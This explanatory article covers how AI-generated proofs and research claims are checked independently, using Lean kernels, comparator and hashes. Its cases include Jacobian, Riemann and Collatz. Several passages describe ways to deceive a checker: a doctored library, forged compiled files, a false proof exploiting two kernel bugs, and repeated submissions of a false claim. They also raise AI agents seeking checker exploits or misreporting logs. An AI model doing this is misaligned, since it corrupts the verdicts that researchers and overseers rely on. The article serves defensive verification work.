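# Independent verification of AI-generated software and research claims

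## Claims, evidence and verdicts: the basic ideas

Independent verification of AI-generated work means testing an AI system's result without taking the word of the system or of the company that runs it. It is needed mostly because AI can produce more than people will read. A computer-checkable proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and came to some 500,000 lines, as Hales recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with 13 million lines, which its AI had generated in 11 days.

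A much smaller case shows the parts of the problem. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false and thanked the company's model Claude Fable 5 for the work, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which move the points of a space around by formulas built from addition and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches or squashes space near each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the conjecture goes, then some other polynomial map puts every point back where it started. A map that sends two points to the same place has no such reversal, so one map with a constant nonzero determinant and two merged points would sink the conjecture. Alpöge's post contained one, taking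 (x, y, z) to three new coordinates:

- f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Here the claim is that the conjecture is false, and the artifact, the released object on which the claim rests, is the formula. The producer is Alpöge with Claude and Anthropic. The checker can be anyone who can do the algebra by hand, and needs no opinion about Anthropic to reach a verdict. The formula maps (0, 0, −1/4) to (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. The first coordinate is then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 and the other two cancel to 0, so the output is the same. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) lists a third point with this output, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), and gives the determinant as −2 everywhere, which can be checked with routine algebra.

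### Four questions about a result

It is easy to run together four questions about a result like this one:

- Does the artifact run again and give the same result?
- Is the result correct?
- Is it the result that the producer advertised?
- Is it new?

Reproduction means running the producer's own artifact again. It exposes missing files, invented output and results that came from luck, but it can require a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at its Fermat proof, his own machine ran out of memory, and he told the company that he could make no claims until he had seen the code compile. He compiled it on a machine Anthropic lent him, which had 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, as he relates in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. Reproduction alone does not establish correctness, since a script with a bug will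 print the same wrong number every time.

Replication goes further by reaching the result through separate means, with new code, data or argument. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) did this for Alpöge's map in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement. Others had already checked the map in Lean, a proof assistant (a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step). Ramos and colleagues used a different proof assistant, Isabelle, to prove that the determinant is −2 everywhere and that the three points share an image. AI helped them write the proofs, but this matters little because Isabelle checked them.

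Alpöge's post said that "the jacobian conjecture is false", which is true of the general form that Ott-Heinrich Keller gave it in 1939. The counterexample is a map in three dimensions. It extends to every higher dimension by leaving the extra coordinates unchanged, but it has no bearing on the two-dimensional version, which is still open and about which Ramos and colleagues expressly claim nothing. The post also made a claim about the AI's part in the discovery. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* pointed out within days that no details of the prompting or of the model's output were public. Checking the formula gives no evidence either way about how much the model did, because the formula is correct whoever found it.

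The gap between a correct result and the advertised one can be worse in software. *Automation and Validation*, a blog post by someone who had worked for Amazon's drone programme, describes collision-avoidance software whose formal proof of correctness held only for two objects flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude. Real aircraft meet neither condition, so the proof was of little practical use.

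Someone has to search the literature to establish whether a result is new, because a rerun can't show this. Novelty was easy to establish for the Jacobian conjecture, because the problem was famous enough that mathematicians would have heard of an earlier counterexample. The answer to an obscure problem may have been in an old paper for decades. A new result may still be uninteresting. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University remarks in Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

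### When checking costs less than producing

The hard part of the Jacobian counterexample was the search through an enormous space of possible formulas; the check is a page of arithmetic. A sudoku has the same lopsided shape. So does factorisation, and Bowers and Ludäscher, in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, work through an example that uses it. They asked Claude whether 474,397,531 is prime. Claude wrote a short program that tried every divisor up to the square root, about 21,781, and answered yes. A sceptic would have to trust that program or repeat the search. Pressed for better evidence, Claude produced a Pratt certificate, a short list of numbers from which anyone can confirm that a number N is prime:

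- the factorisation of N − 1, here 474,397,530 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³;
- a "witness" a, here 46,305,020, such that a^(N−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by N, while a^((N−1)/q) does not for any of the primes q = 2, 3, 5 and 251.

This is enough because the two conditions on a force the remainders of its successive powers on division by N to run through exactly N − 1 different values before they repeat. None of those values shares a factor with N. There are only N − 1 nonzero remainders, so no number from 1 to N − 1 shares a factor with N, and N is therefore prime.

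Finding the factors of N − 1 takes a search, but multiplying them back together takes seconds. The large powers are also quick to compute, because repeated squaring reaches a^(N−1) in 28 squarings and some extra multiplications. For a nine-digit number, the difference in computer time between trial division and this check is negligible. But the time for trial division grows with the square root of N, while the time for the check grows roughly as a small power of the number of digits. At a hundred digits, trial division is impractical, while the check still takes only a moment.

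Not every result comes with a certificate. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a weaker form of checking that is very common. Nobody can confirm a 50-page proof as a whole, but if someone alleges an error at one step, others can check that step. A confirmed error shows that the answer is wrong. If no error turns up, the answer has only survived so far. For example, Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, both well-known mathematicians, each claimed to have proved the Jacobian conjecture, and each argument turned out to contain a subtle mistake.

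Software tests, which benchmarks such as SWE-bench use to grade code changes, are one-sided in the same way. For example, a function that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year passes tests on 2023, 2024 and 2025 but wrongly calls 2100 a leap year.

Open-ended prose is even harder to verify, since it may contain no error that a program could detect. Bowers and Ludäscher also had an AI chart the arguments in four briefs from a US Supreme Court case about whether a disability-rights tester may sue a hotel where she never meant to stay. The chart had 40 arguments and 92 links of attack or support between them. The AI then wrote a script to verify its chart. The script confirms that every link joins two existing arguments. It also always prints that the order of the filings is consistent, although the code in the paper never compares one filing with another. Even a chart that passes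 every such test can be legally wrong in ways that only a lawyer would notice.

### Lean: statements, proofs and the kernel

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that offers a general way to turn a mathematical proof into a certificate. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft. A person or an AI writes a formal statement, which is code that defines what the theorem asserts, and a proof, which is code that Lean uses to build a proof term. The proof term records every logical step. A small program called the kernel then checks the term and accepts or rejects it.

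*Lean*, a set of notes from an MIT cryptography course (Subramanian, 2026), puts the reference kernel at about 8,000 lines of code. If the kernel is sound, the process that searches for a proof can be arbitrarily complicated and unreliable. A language model's bad guesses waste only computing time, because the kernel rejects them. This is how checkers could certify the 17-million-line AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026 in a day.

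Most proofs draw on Mathlib, the community's reviewed library, which by Hales's count holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in 2.5 million lines. Someone who needs a standard inequality can cite it from Mathlib instead of proving it again.

Underneath everything lie the axioms, which Lean takes without proof. Three are standard:

- Two statements that imply each other count as equal.
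- Objects that a mathematician has declared equivalent become equal once grouped into classes.
- From any nonempty collection one may take an element without specifying which.

Anyone can add more axioms, including the theorem to be proved. The placeholder "sorry" has a similar effect, standing in for a missing proof so that the rest of a file can compile. overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* introduces it to newcomers by using it to "prove" that 2 = 2. Lean flags a sorry in the theorem on the screen, but one in an earlier result that the theorem depends on is less obvious. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the editor still shows its tick marks in that case, and the user has to ask Lean for the list of axioms, where an entry called sorryAx reveals the missing proof. The same list shows any axioms added deliberately, and Rute (2025) warned on the Lean community's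 chat forum that each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

None of this concerns the meaning of the statement. Buzzard's post gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean compiles it, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The code omits the requirement that a, b and c be positive.

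The mistake is harmless in this case because a sound kernel will not accept a proof of a false statement. It becomes dangerous when the statement is negated. "It is not the case that for all natural numbers…" has a valid proof that uses the zeros, so a producer could announce that Lean had confirmed a counterexample to Fermat, and every step of the proof would check. *Automation and Validation* judges it far more likely that someone has proved the wrong statement than that the prover has accepted a wrong proof, and that seems right for work written in good faith.

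The Lean Language Reference classes unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious, along with code written to deceive, and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. The person checking the proof writes the statement to be proved in a separate file. Comparator builds the producer's file in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer, and confirms that it proves this statement using only permitted axioms. It then runs the proof through the kernel again.

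The documentation for Lean's *Comparator* lists what the user must still assume: that the checker's own file and everything it imports are trustworthy, that the sandbox holds, that the kernel is correct, and that the operating system and hardware work. These assumptions form the verdict's trusted base, meaning everything that must be right for the verdict to be right but that the check itself does not test. Using several kernels can reduce how much must be trusted, because a false proof would pass them all only if each had a flaw. De Moura reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that Lean now comes with four additional kernels. The wording of the statement remains in the trusted base however many kernels accept the proof.

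### Which file did the checker check?

Producers keep editing files after a checker has finished. The Proof.lean that passed on Monday may differ from the Proof.lean on Tuesday, so a verdict on "the proof" doesn't identify which version was checked. The usual remedy is to include a cryptographic hash in the verdict. A hash is a short string that a fixed procedure computes from a file's contents, and it serves as the file's fingerprint. The common procedure SHA-256 produces a string of 64 characters, whatever the file's length. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The procedure is designed so that nobody can in practice construct two different files with the same hash. Anyone can compute the hash of their own copy and compare it with the one in the verdict to see whether the verdict applies.

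A hash doesn't show whether a file is any good or who checked it. To show who checked it, the checker can sign a record of what they did to the file with that hash. This signed record is called an attestation.

A verdict should also state the versions of the checking software. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a one-theorem Lean file that rests on two axioms under Lean 4.35.0 and on three under 4.36.0, though nobody had changed the file. The theorem was still true, but a verdict that said "uses only these two axioms" without naming the release became wrong for anyone using the newer one.

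### How many accepted claims are wrong

Suppose a checker handles many claims. A share p of them is true. The checker accepts true claims at rate a and false ones at rate b, so that b is the rate of false acceptance. Out of all claims, a share pa is true and accepted, and a share (1 − p)b is false and accepted. The wrong share of the accepted claims is therefore

(1 − p)b / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Take p = 0.3, a = 0.95 and b = 0.2, and imagine 1,000 claims. Of the 300 true ones the checker accepts 285. Of the 700 false ones it accepts 140. That makes 425 acceptances, and 140 of them, or 33%, are wrong, from a checker that sounds respectable on paper. Changing one number at a time shows what drives the result:

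| Share of claims that are true (p) | True claims accepted (a) | False claims accepted (b) | Wrong share of accepted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 33% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 | 32% |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 2.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 2.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 80% |

A checker's acceptances become much more reliable if it accepts fewer false claims or receives a larger share of true ones, but barely more reliable if it stops rejecting true claims. The same checker can be wrong in one of every 44 acceptances or in four of every five, depending on who submits the claims. The false-acceptance rate, b, is the hard rate to measure because it requires testing the checker on claims already known to be false.

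A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first's. If a claim must pass two such checks, each with the original rates, the share of passing claims that are wrong falls from 33% to about 9%. Running the same check twice repeats the same mistakes and leaves the share at 33%, which is the practical reason to prefer replication to reproduction.

Retries have the opposite effect. An AI system can submit ten versions of a false claim as easily as one. If the checker has an independent 0.2 chance of accepting each version, it will accept at least one of the ten 89% of the time. If all 1,000 claims get ten attempts each, about two thirds of the accepted ones are wrong.

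## The Riemann hypothesis proof: certifying 17 million lines in a day

On 20 November 2026, four months after his counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note and a 14-part Lean archive on his website, announcing that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that a prose version Alpöge drafted with Claude ran past 250,000 pages, and he chose not to publish it. Volunteers who unpacked the archive counted 175,187 files and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no comments. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, gives its length as 17,507,967 lines, about seven times that of Mathlib.

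Bernhard Riemann formulated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, ζ, which takes complex numbers to complex numbers and encodes the distribution of the primes. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2, so they all lie on one vertical line in the complex plane. If it holds, the count of primes up to a given size stays about as close as it can to its predicted value. Thousands of published results assume it.

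The Jacobian counterexample took a page of arithmetic to check. Reading the new archive at one line every five seconds, forty hours a week, would take about 12 years. Yet *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement certifying it, came out the next day and expressed "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, endorsed it.

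### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard had set out on Xena four questions to ask about any Lean repository, particularly an AI-generated one, before calling its theorem correct. The communities answered them in order:

| Buzzard's question | The communities' answer on 21 November |
|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal one? | Yes. The theorem uses Mathlib's own definition of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. |
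| Does the code compile? | Yes. Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same export file. |
| Does the code prove the theorem as stated? | Yes. Two separate tools matched the proved theorem to Mathlib's statement. |
| Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel? | No. The official kernel and several independent checkers accepted the proof, two of them with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one. |

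Only the first question needs a person, and it can be hard to answer. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, that rests on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. He also discusses the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The AI company Axiom recently proved this theorem in Lean, and some 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its version means. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list. He thinks the best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that its code proves it. This reasoning is sensible, since an error in a definition would probably have made the theorem false, but it is odd for a checker to rely on the proof as evidence that the statement is correct.

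The Riemann hypothesis is much easier on this score, because Mathlib already contained a definition. It fits on two lines. In ordinary notation, for every complex number s, if

- ζ(s) = 0,
- s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and
- s ≠ 1,

then the real part of s is 1/2.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes each condition in turn to see what it does. Without the second, s = −2 is a counterexample, because the trivial zeros are real and lie off the line. The third condition, s ≠ 1, excludes a point where the zeta function has no value. A function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction happens to produce (γ − log 4π)/2 there, or about −0.977, where γ is Euler's constant. When the mathematician David Loeffler first announced a formal statement of the hypothesis, it lacked this condition, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem.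 If the arbitrary value had been 0, that statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. Because the value isn't 0, the condition changes nothing, and Lean proves that the versions with and without it are equivalent.

People had settled this long before Alpöge's release, without any particular proof in mind, which is largely why the communities could answer the first question within a day. The archive's other four theorems received less of this scrutiny. One restates the Riemann hypothesis. Three extend it to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of zeta that govern primes in arithmetic progressions, and their formal statements came with the release. The joint statement certifies the Riemann hypothesis and does not mention them. They are also narrower than the label "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" may suggest, since mathematicians often use it for broader families of functions.

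### From tick marks to comparator

Machines can answer the other three questions, but how much machinery this takes depends on who wrote the proof. The Lean Language Reference calls a proof attempt honest if it is meant to produce a valid proof, even if it contains many mistakes. A malicious attempt is meant to mislead the reader, exploit a bug or compromise the computer. As the previous section noted, unreviewed AI output is treated as malicious, as a precaution. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being explicitly asked to. But an agent that gets credit for an accepted proof has a reason to look for such a bug, and nobody had read Alpöge's 175,187 files to check for an exploit.

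The manual lists four checks, each of which catches what the ones before it catch and something more:

| Check | What it adds | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Blue tick marks in the editor | Catches unfinished steps in the theorem itself | A "sorry" or an extra axiom in an earlier result |
| List of axioms | Catches both of those | Code that slips a theorem into Lean's records without a kernel check |
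| Kernel replay of the compiled files | Catches that code, and bugs in how Lean keeps its records | Forged compiled files, or code that changes what the statement means |
| Comparator with external checkers | Catches deliberate deception, and bugs that only some of the checkers have | A wrong statement in the checker's own file, an escape from the sandbox, or a bug common to all the checkers |

The gap between the third check and the fourth exists because Lean is a programming language whose libraries can add notation and run their own code during compilation. If a producer supplied a doctored Mathlib that defined "riemannZeta" as the constant function 1, it would have no zeros, and "every nontrivial zero has real part 1/2" would be vacuously true. The theorem would still look right, the axioms would be standard, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof.

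Comparator closes this gap by starting from a file that the producer never touches. For the Riemann proof, members of the community wrote a short "challenge" file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorem, with "sorry" where the proof would go. Alpöge's archive is the "solution". According to the documentation for Lean's comparator, the program then works as follows:

1. It builds the challenge in a sandbox and exports the result, that is, writes out every definition, statement and proof term as data.
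2. It does the same with the solution.
3. It compares every definition that the challenge's statement uses, directly or through other definitions, with the one of the same name in the solution. The doctored zeta function would fail here.
4. It confirms that the solution's theorem uses only the permitted axioms.
5. It replays the exported solution through the kernel, and through other kernels if the user asks for them.

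The export matters because compiling a Lean file means running whatever code the file contains. Buzzard put Anthropic's Fermat proof in a sandbox before he tried to compile it, since AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files. A subtler attack would replace the theorem in the challenge with an easier one, which is why the documentation tells users not to compile the solution before running comparator. Compiled files aren't safe either. Lean loads them straight into memory and follows the addresses they contain, so a forged file could attack the program that reads it. An export has no code to run. The worst it can contain is a proof built to exploit a bug in a kernel, which is the reason for using more than one kernel.

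None of this works if the challenge leaves part of the answer for the solution to fill in. The documentation gives the example of a challenge that asks for a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, where the intended answer is "true" or "false". A solution can give the Riemann hypothesis itself as the answer and prove the equivalence in one line. The documentation therefore requires a further check of the answer to such challenges, possibly by a person. Alpöge's theorem did not need this check because it left nothing to fill in.

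### Sutherland's record

The communities' statement is short and leaves out most of the evidence behind it. The fullest record is *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, which Andrew Sutherland (2026), a mathematician at MIT, began on the day of the release. These were its main entries at 22:05 UTC that day. A module is a single Lean file, and nanoda, con-leche, con-ron and lean4lean are kernels other than Lean's official one.

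| Check | Status | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules | pass | No errors; finished at 16:43 |
| Axioms behind the five theorems | pass | The three standard ones only |
| Mathlib files against the official copies | pass | 8,322 files, identical byte for byte |
| Official kernel, replay of every module | pass | No rejections; finished about 18:17 |
| nanoda on the full export | accepts | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
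| con-leche, latest version, on the full export | accepts | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, module by module | pass | Five modules needed a higher step limit |
| Official kernel on the full export | running | No verdict yet |
| Comparator from start to finish | running | Statements and axioms passed; kernels in progress |
| con-leche and con-ron as shipped with Lean 4.36.0 | declined | Too old to support one definition in the proof |
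| lean4lean as shipped with Lean 4.36.0 | not applicable | Cannot read the older core library |

The bottom four rows make this record a model for others. The shipped versions of con-leche and con-ron stopped with exit code 2, meaning they met a construction they don't support. Many scripts treat any exit code other than 0 as failure, so someone relying on one could have announced, in good faith, that two formally verified checkers had rejected the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Leaving the rows out would also have misled readers, because those who tried the checkers on their own copy of Lean would have got a failure that the record didn't mention.

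Five modules hit lean4lean's default step limit and passed when Sutherland raised it. Raising the limit is harmless because it affects how long the checker keeps computing, not what counts as a valid step. Readers who want to confirm this can check the logs he posted of both the timeouts and the reruns.

He also recorded exactly what he had checked. The page gives the SHA-256 hashes of the exported proof (beginning 5ea74b91) and the exported challenge (beginning bd484ac9), along with the exact version of each checker. The challenge hash matches the one that a separate community project had published. This record soon became useful, because the files meant by "the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis" could change from one minute to the next. Dehaye reports that the Lean community merged more than 6,000 changes to its copy of the proof within a week, at peaks of 460 an hour, and cut about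 a fifth of the lines before a much shorter version replaced it.

The joint statement, by contrast, contains no hash and relies on a link to Sutherland's page. It also slightly overstates the progress of the checks, listing Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had checked the exported proof. Maier found that those runs still had no result on the morning of 22 November. By then the official kernel had accepted every module, but from the compiled files rather than the safer export. Comparator's kernel stages on the main proof were also unfinished, and Buzzard had said he was waiting for them.

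I would not make much of this gap as evidence about the theorem, 

since nanoda and con-leche had both accepted the same export. Another run had also gone further: Maier reports a full comparator pass for Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Volunteers had derived it from Alpöge's theorem, so that run had to cover his proof too.

### Claude on both sides

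A single company's model, Anthropic's Claude, helped produce the proof, run the checks and build the fastest checker. The proof came from an Anthropic employee working with Claude. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude also wrote the fastest checker, con-leche, and the proof that it is consistent, under what de Moura calls heavy supervision by Breitner.

Claude Code only started the checking programs, whose results don't depend on who starts them. If it had instead read the proof and judged it sound, that would have been weak evidence, because a model may well miss the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. Claude Code could still have run a check on the wrong file, skipped a module that failed, or misreported a log. Rerunning the checks would expose any of these errors, and Sutherland posted the export and the commands for doing so.

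Many people reran the checks. Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University also compiled the code, according to a round-up by Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Others rebuilt the archive in a sandbox with no network access and got an identical export, which Maier says closed a gap from the first day. Rubinstein (2026) of the University of Waterloo describes his own rerun from Alpöge's archive in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. By 21 November he had compiled every module, listed the axioms, replayed everything through the official kernel and run nanoda, all without errors. Like Sutherland, he used Claude Code, so his rerun is less independent of Sutherland's than it looks. The communities do not say how many of their dozens of successful builds involved an AI agent.

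A rerun cannot reveal a flaw in the checker itself, so using different kernels matters more for finding one than the number of people who run them. The different kernels also provide a fairly good answer to the worry about Claude. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda in Rust, as de Moura (2026) notes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, and lean4lean is Mario Carneiro's project. Someone who distrusts everything Claude built can ignore con-leche and con-ron and still have three kernels that accepted the proof in one form or another.

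All of them implement the same logic, which could in principle lead to a contradiction. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) cites earlier work showing that Lean's logic is free of contradiction exactly when a certain extension of standard set theory is. The extension assumes infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", infinities so large that the standard axioms can't prove they exist. Few mathematicians worry about this, but it is what the communities mean when they call con-leche's guarantee "relative to set theory".

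On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a much shorter proof of the same five theorems. Rubinstein puts its compact edition at about 76,000 lines in 794 modules. He ran comparator on it with six kernels, and all six accepted it after five hours. His cluster doesn't allow comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result. The short version reworks Alpöge's argument, so it is not a full replication. But it is a complete proof, so a fault in the original 17 million lines would now cast doubt on the theorem only if the rewriting had preserved it.

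A small gap remains. The file that states the theorems is byte-for-byte identical in the old and new releases, but the releases build on different versions of Mathlib, which defines the terms used in that file. Artificial Wasteland reports that Sutherland found the top-level definitions the same and some lower-level ones different, and that he had not formally checked that the two versions are equivalent.

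### What a check costs

Anyone who downloads Sutherland's export can skip compilation. Running comparator on it takes roughly 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 gigabytes of disk space. The latest con-leche needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and finishes in under four minutes on 64 threads. A single thread would take at most three and a half hours, compared with about 37 hours for nanoda. A university department can easily afford the hardware, but an ordinary laptop doesn't have enough memory.

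Anthropic solved the same problem for the Fermat proof by lending Buzzard a 96-core machine. This created a smaller problem because it made the producer's hardware part of the trusted base, and whoever controls a computer can in principle control what its programs report. Nothing suggests that Anthropic interfered, but a checker who wants to rule out interference needs a machine from someone else. For the Riemann proof, MIT and Waterloo had such machines.

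The files are getting bigger. De Moura mentions a repository of more than 50 million lines for the general Courtade–Kumar theorem, and proposals for libraries of over a billion lines. Alpöge's export takes up 61.6 gigabytes once unpacked. At the same size per line, a billion lines would take up about 3.5 terabytes. De Moura says the current way of using external kernels does not scale that far, and that Lean needs a more compact export format and checkers that can recheck only what has changed. Until Lean has these, fewer outsiders will be able to check the largest proofs than smaller ones.

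### What the verdict leaves out

The communities certified that the theorem is true and that Alpöge's archive proves it, but neither they nor anyone else could explain why it is true. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," Buzzard told The Register (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. Torres notes that the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced that day by how "digested" they were, and put this one last.

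The verdict also does not establish how much of the work Claude did. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea and describes being far outpaced near the end. The journalist Konstantin Kakaes, as summarised by Torres, emphasises months of repeated work under expert guidance. Both accounts may be right, and the Lean files cannot settle the question, just as the Jacobian formula could not.

The certificate also does not settle whether the Clay Mathematics Institute will award its Millennium Prize for the problem. On 25 November, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) listed the institute's recognition and a definitive exposition as still outstanding.

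A proof that people can read can also be hard to check. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Torres reports, Vakil added that several people had found problems in the proof with the help of AI models.

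Both Lean and human experts have checked the proof, from earlier in November, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. Under the theorem, a quantum computer answering a yes-or-no question cannot get by with exponentially fewer reads of the data than a classical computer on most random inputs. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof on the third day of a run, using an Anthropic model that is not public. Lean accepted the proof, and Scott Aaronson, who co-proposed the conjecture, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had also gone through the argument and understood it. By reading it, they check the formal statement as well as the proof, and they can judge where else the method might work.

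That kind of reading has only begun for the Riemann proof. Rubinstein's guide to the argument, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further assumptions, none of which it proves outright.

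## The false Collatz disproof that Lean accepted

In July 2026, four months before the Riemann proof, two Lean kernels accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd.

Ramana Kumar published the disproof on 25 July, in a Lean repository he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan traced it to a bug in the kernel and reduced it to a short proof of "False", Lean's name for a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the same bug could have been used to "prove" the Collatz conjecture, and the disproof is no evidence about whether the conjecture is true. The Lean team had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report, according to de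 Moura's postmortem, and released a patched version the same day.

Kumar seems to have meant the disproof partly as a stunt, according to *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, a LessWrong post by Max, who works in security and formal methods, and Thomas, a Lean programmer. Max writes that Kumar used the bug "cheekily" to launch a company whose product relies on Candle, a proof checker with its own proof of correctness. Kumar is one of Candle's authors.

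### The missing check

The flaw was in how Lean's kernel handled one kind of definition. Lean users often define objects by listing the ways to build them. For instance, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. The kernel first translates some complicated definitions of this kind into a simpler form. In one case, the translation dropped part of the definition, and the kernel never checked that part. The rules of Lean's logic forbid the definition in Kumar's file, so de Moura calls this an implementation bug rather than a flaw in the underlying theory.

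Typing the bad definition into Lean in the ordinary way produces an error, because the software that processes input before the kernel checks the part that the kernel missed. Honest authors were therefore unlikely to run into the bug. But Lean allows files to bypass that software, so the bug mattered for any AI-written proof that nobody has read.

Most of the checks that Lean's manual recommends would not have caught the false disproof. The list of axioms would have shown nothing wrong, and a replay would have used the same faulty kernel. Even comparator, the strongest of the recommended checks, was vulnerable if it used only the official kernel, according to Lean's release note for version 4.32.2 (2026). The note advises anyone who has to deal with malicious proofs to upgrade both Lean and nanoda, the main external kernel.

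Comparator had done better against a bug that the Lean team fixed six days earlier, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to Lean's note for version 4.32.1 (2026), an attacker could exploit that bug only by running code in the same process as the kernel. Comparator keeps such code in a separate process. The Collatz flaw was worse because the bad definition survives export, so using separate processes doesn't help.

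### Why the second kernel accepted it too

In slides from June, the Lean FRO had argued that Lean benefits from extra kernels because a disagreement between two kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. Kumar's file produced no disagreement, since it passed both the official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda.

Nanoda, Chris Bailey's separately written checker, did not have the official kernel's bug because it checked the part of the definition that the official kernel skipped. But it had an unrelated gap in how it checked another kind of expression. Kumar's file exploited both flaws by putting an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted into the part that the official kernel skipped.

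Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and Bailey's project had a fix about a week before Gopinathan's report. An up-to-date nanoda would therefore have rejected the disproof on the day it appeared. Lean4lean would not have helped, because its code for these definitions was ported from the official kernel and has the same flaw.

A single file exploited two unrelated bugs, one of them just reported, which is a little suspicious. According to de Moura, Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner hypothesizes that models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available, which would explain why several surfaced at once.

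### The arithmetic of a second opinion

Suppose that each of two checkers misses 10% of bad proofs. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Real checkers are rarely that independent. One may copy another's code, as lean4lean did, or two programmers may stumble over the same difficult part of the logic. If both checkers have miss rate m and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of bad proofs that both miss is

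m² + ρm(1 − m).

The first term is the independent case, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. With m = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the total is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. If the first checker misses a bad proof, the second also misses it 55% of the time, compared with 10% if the two were independent.

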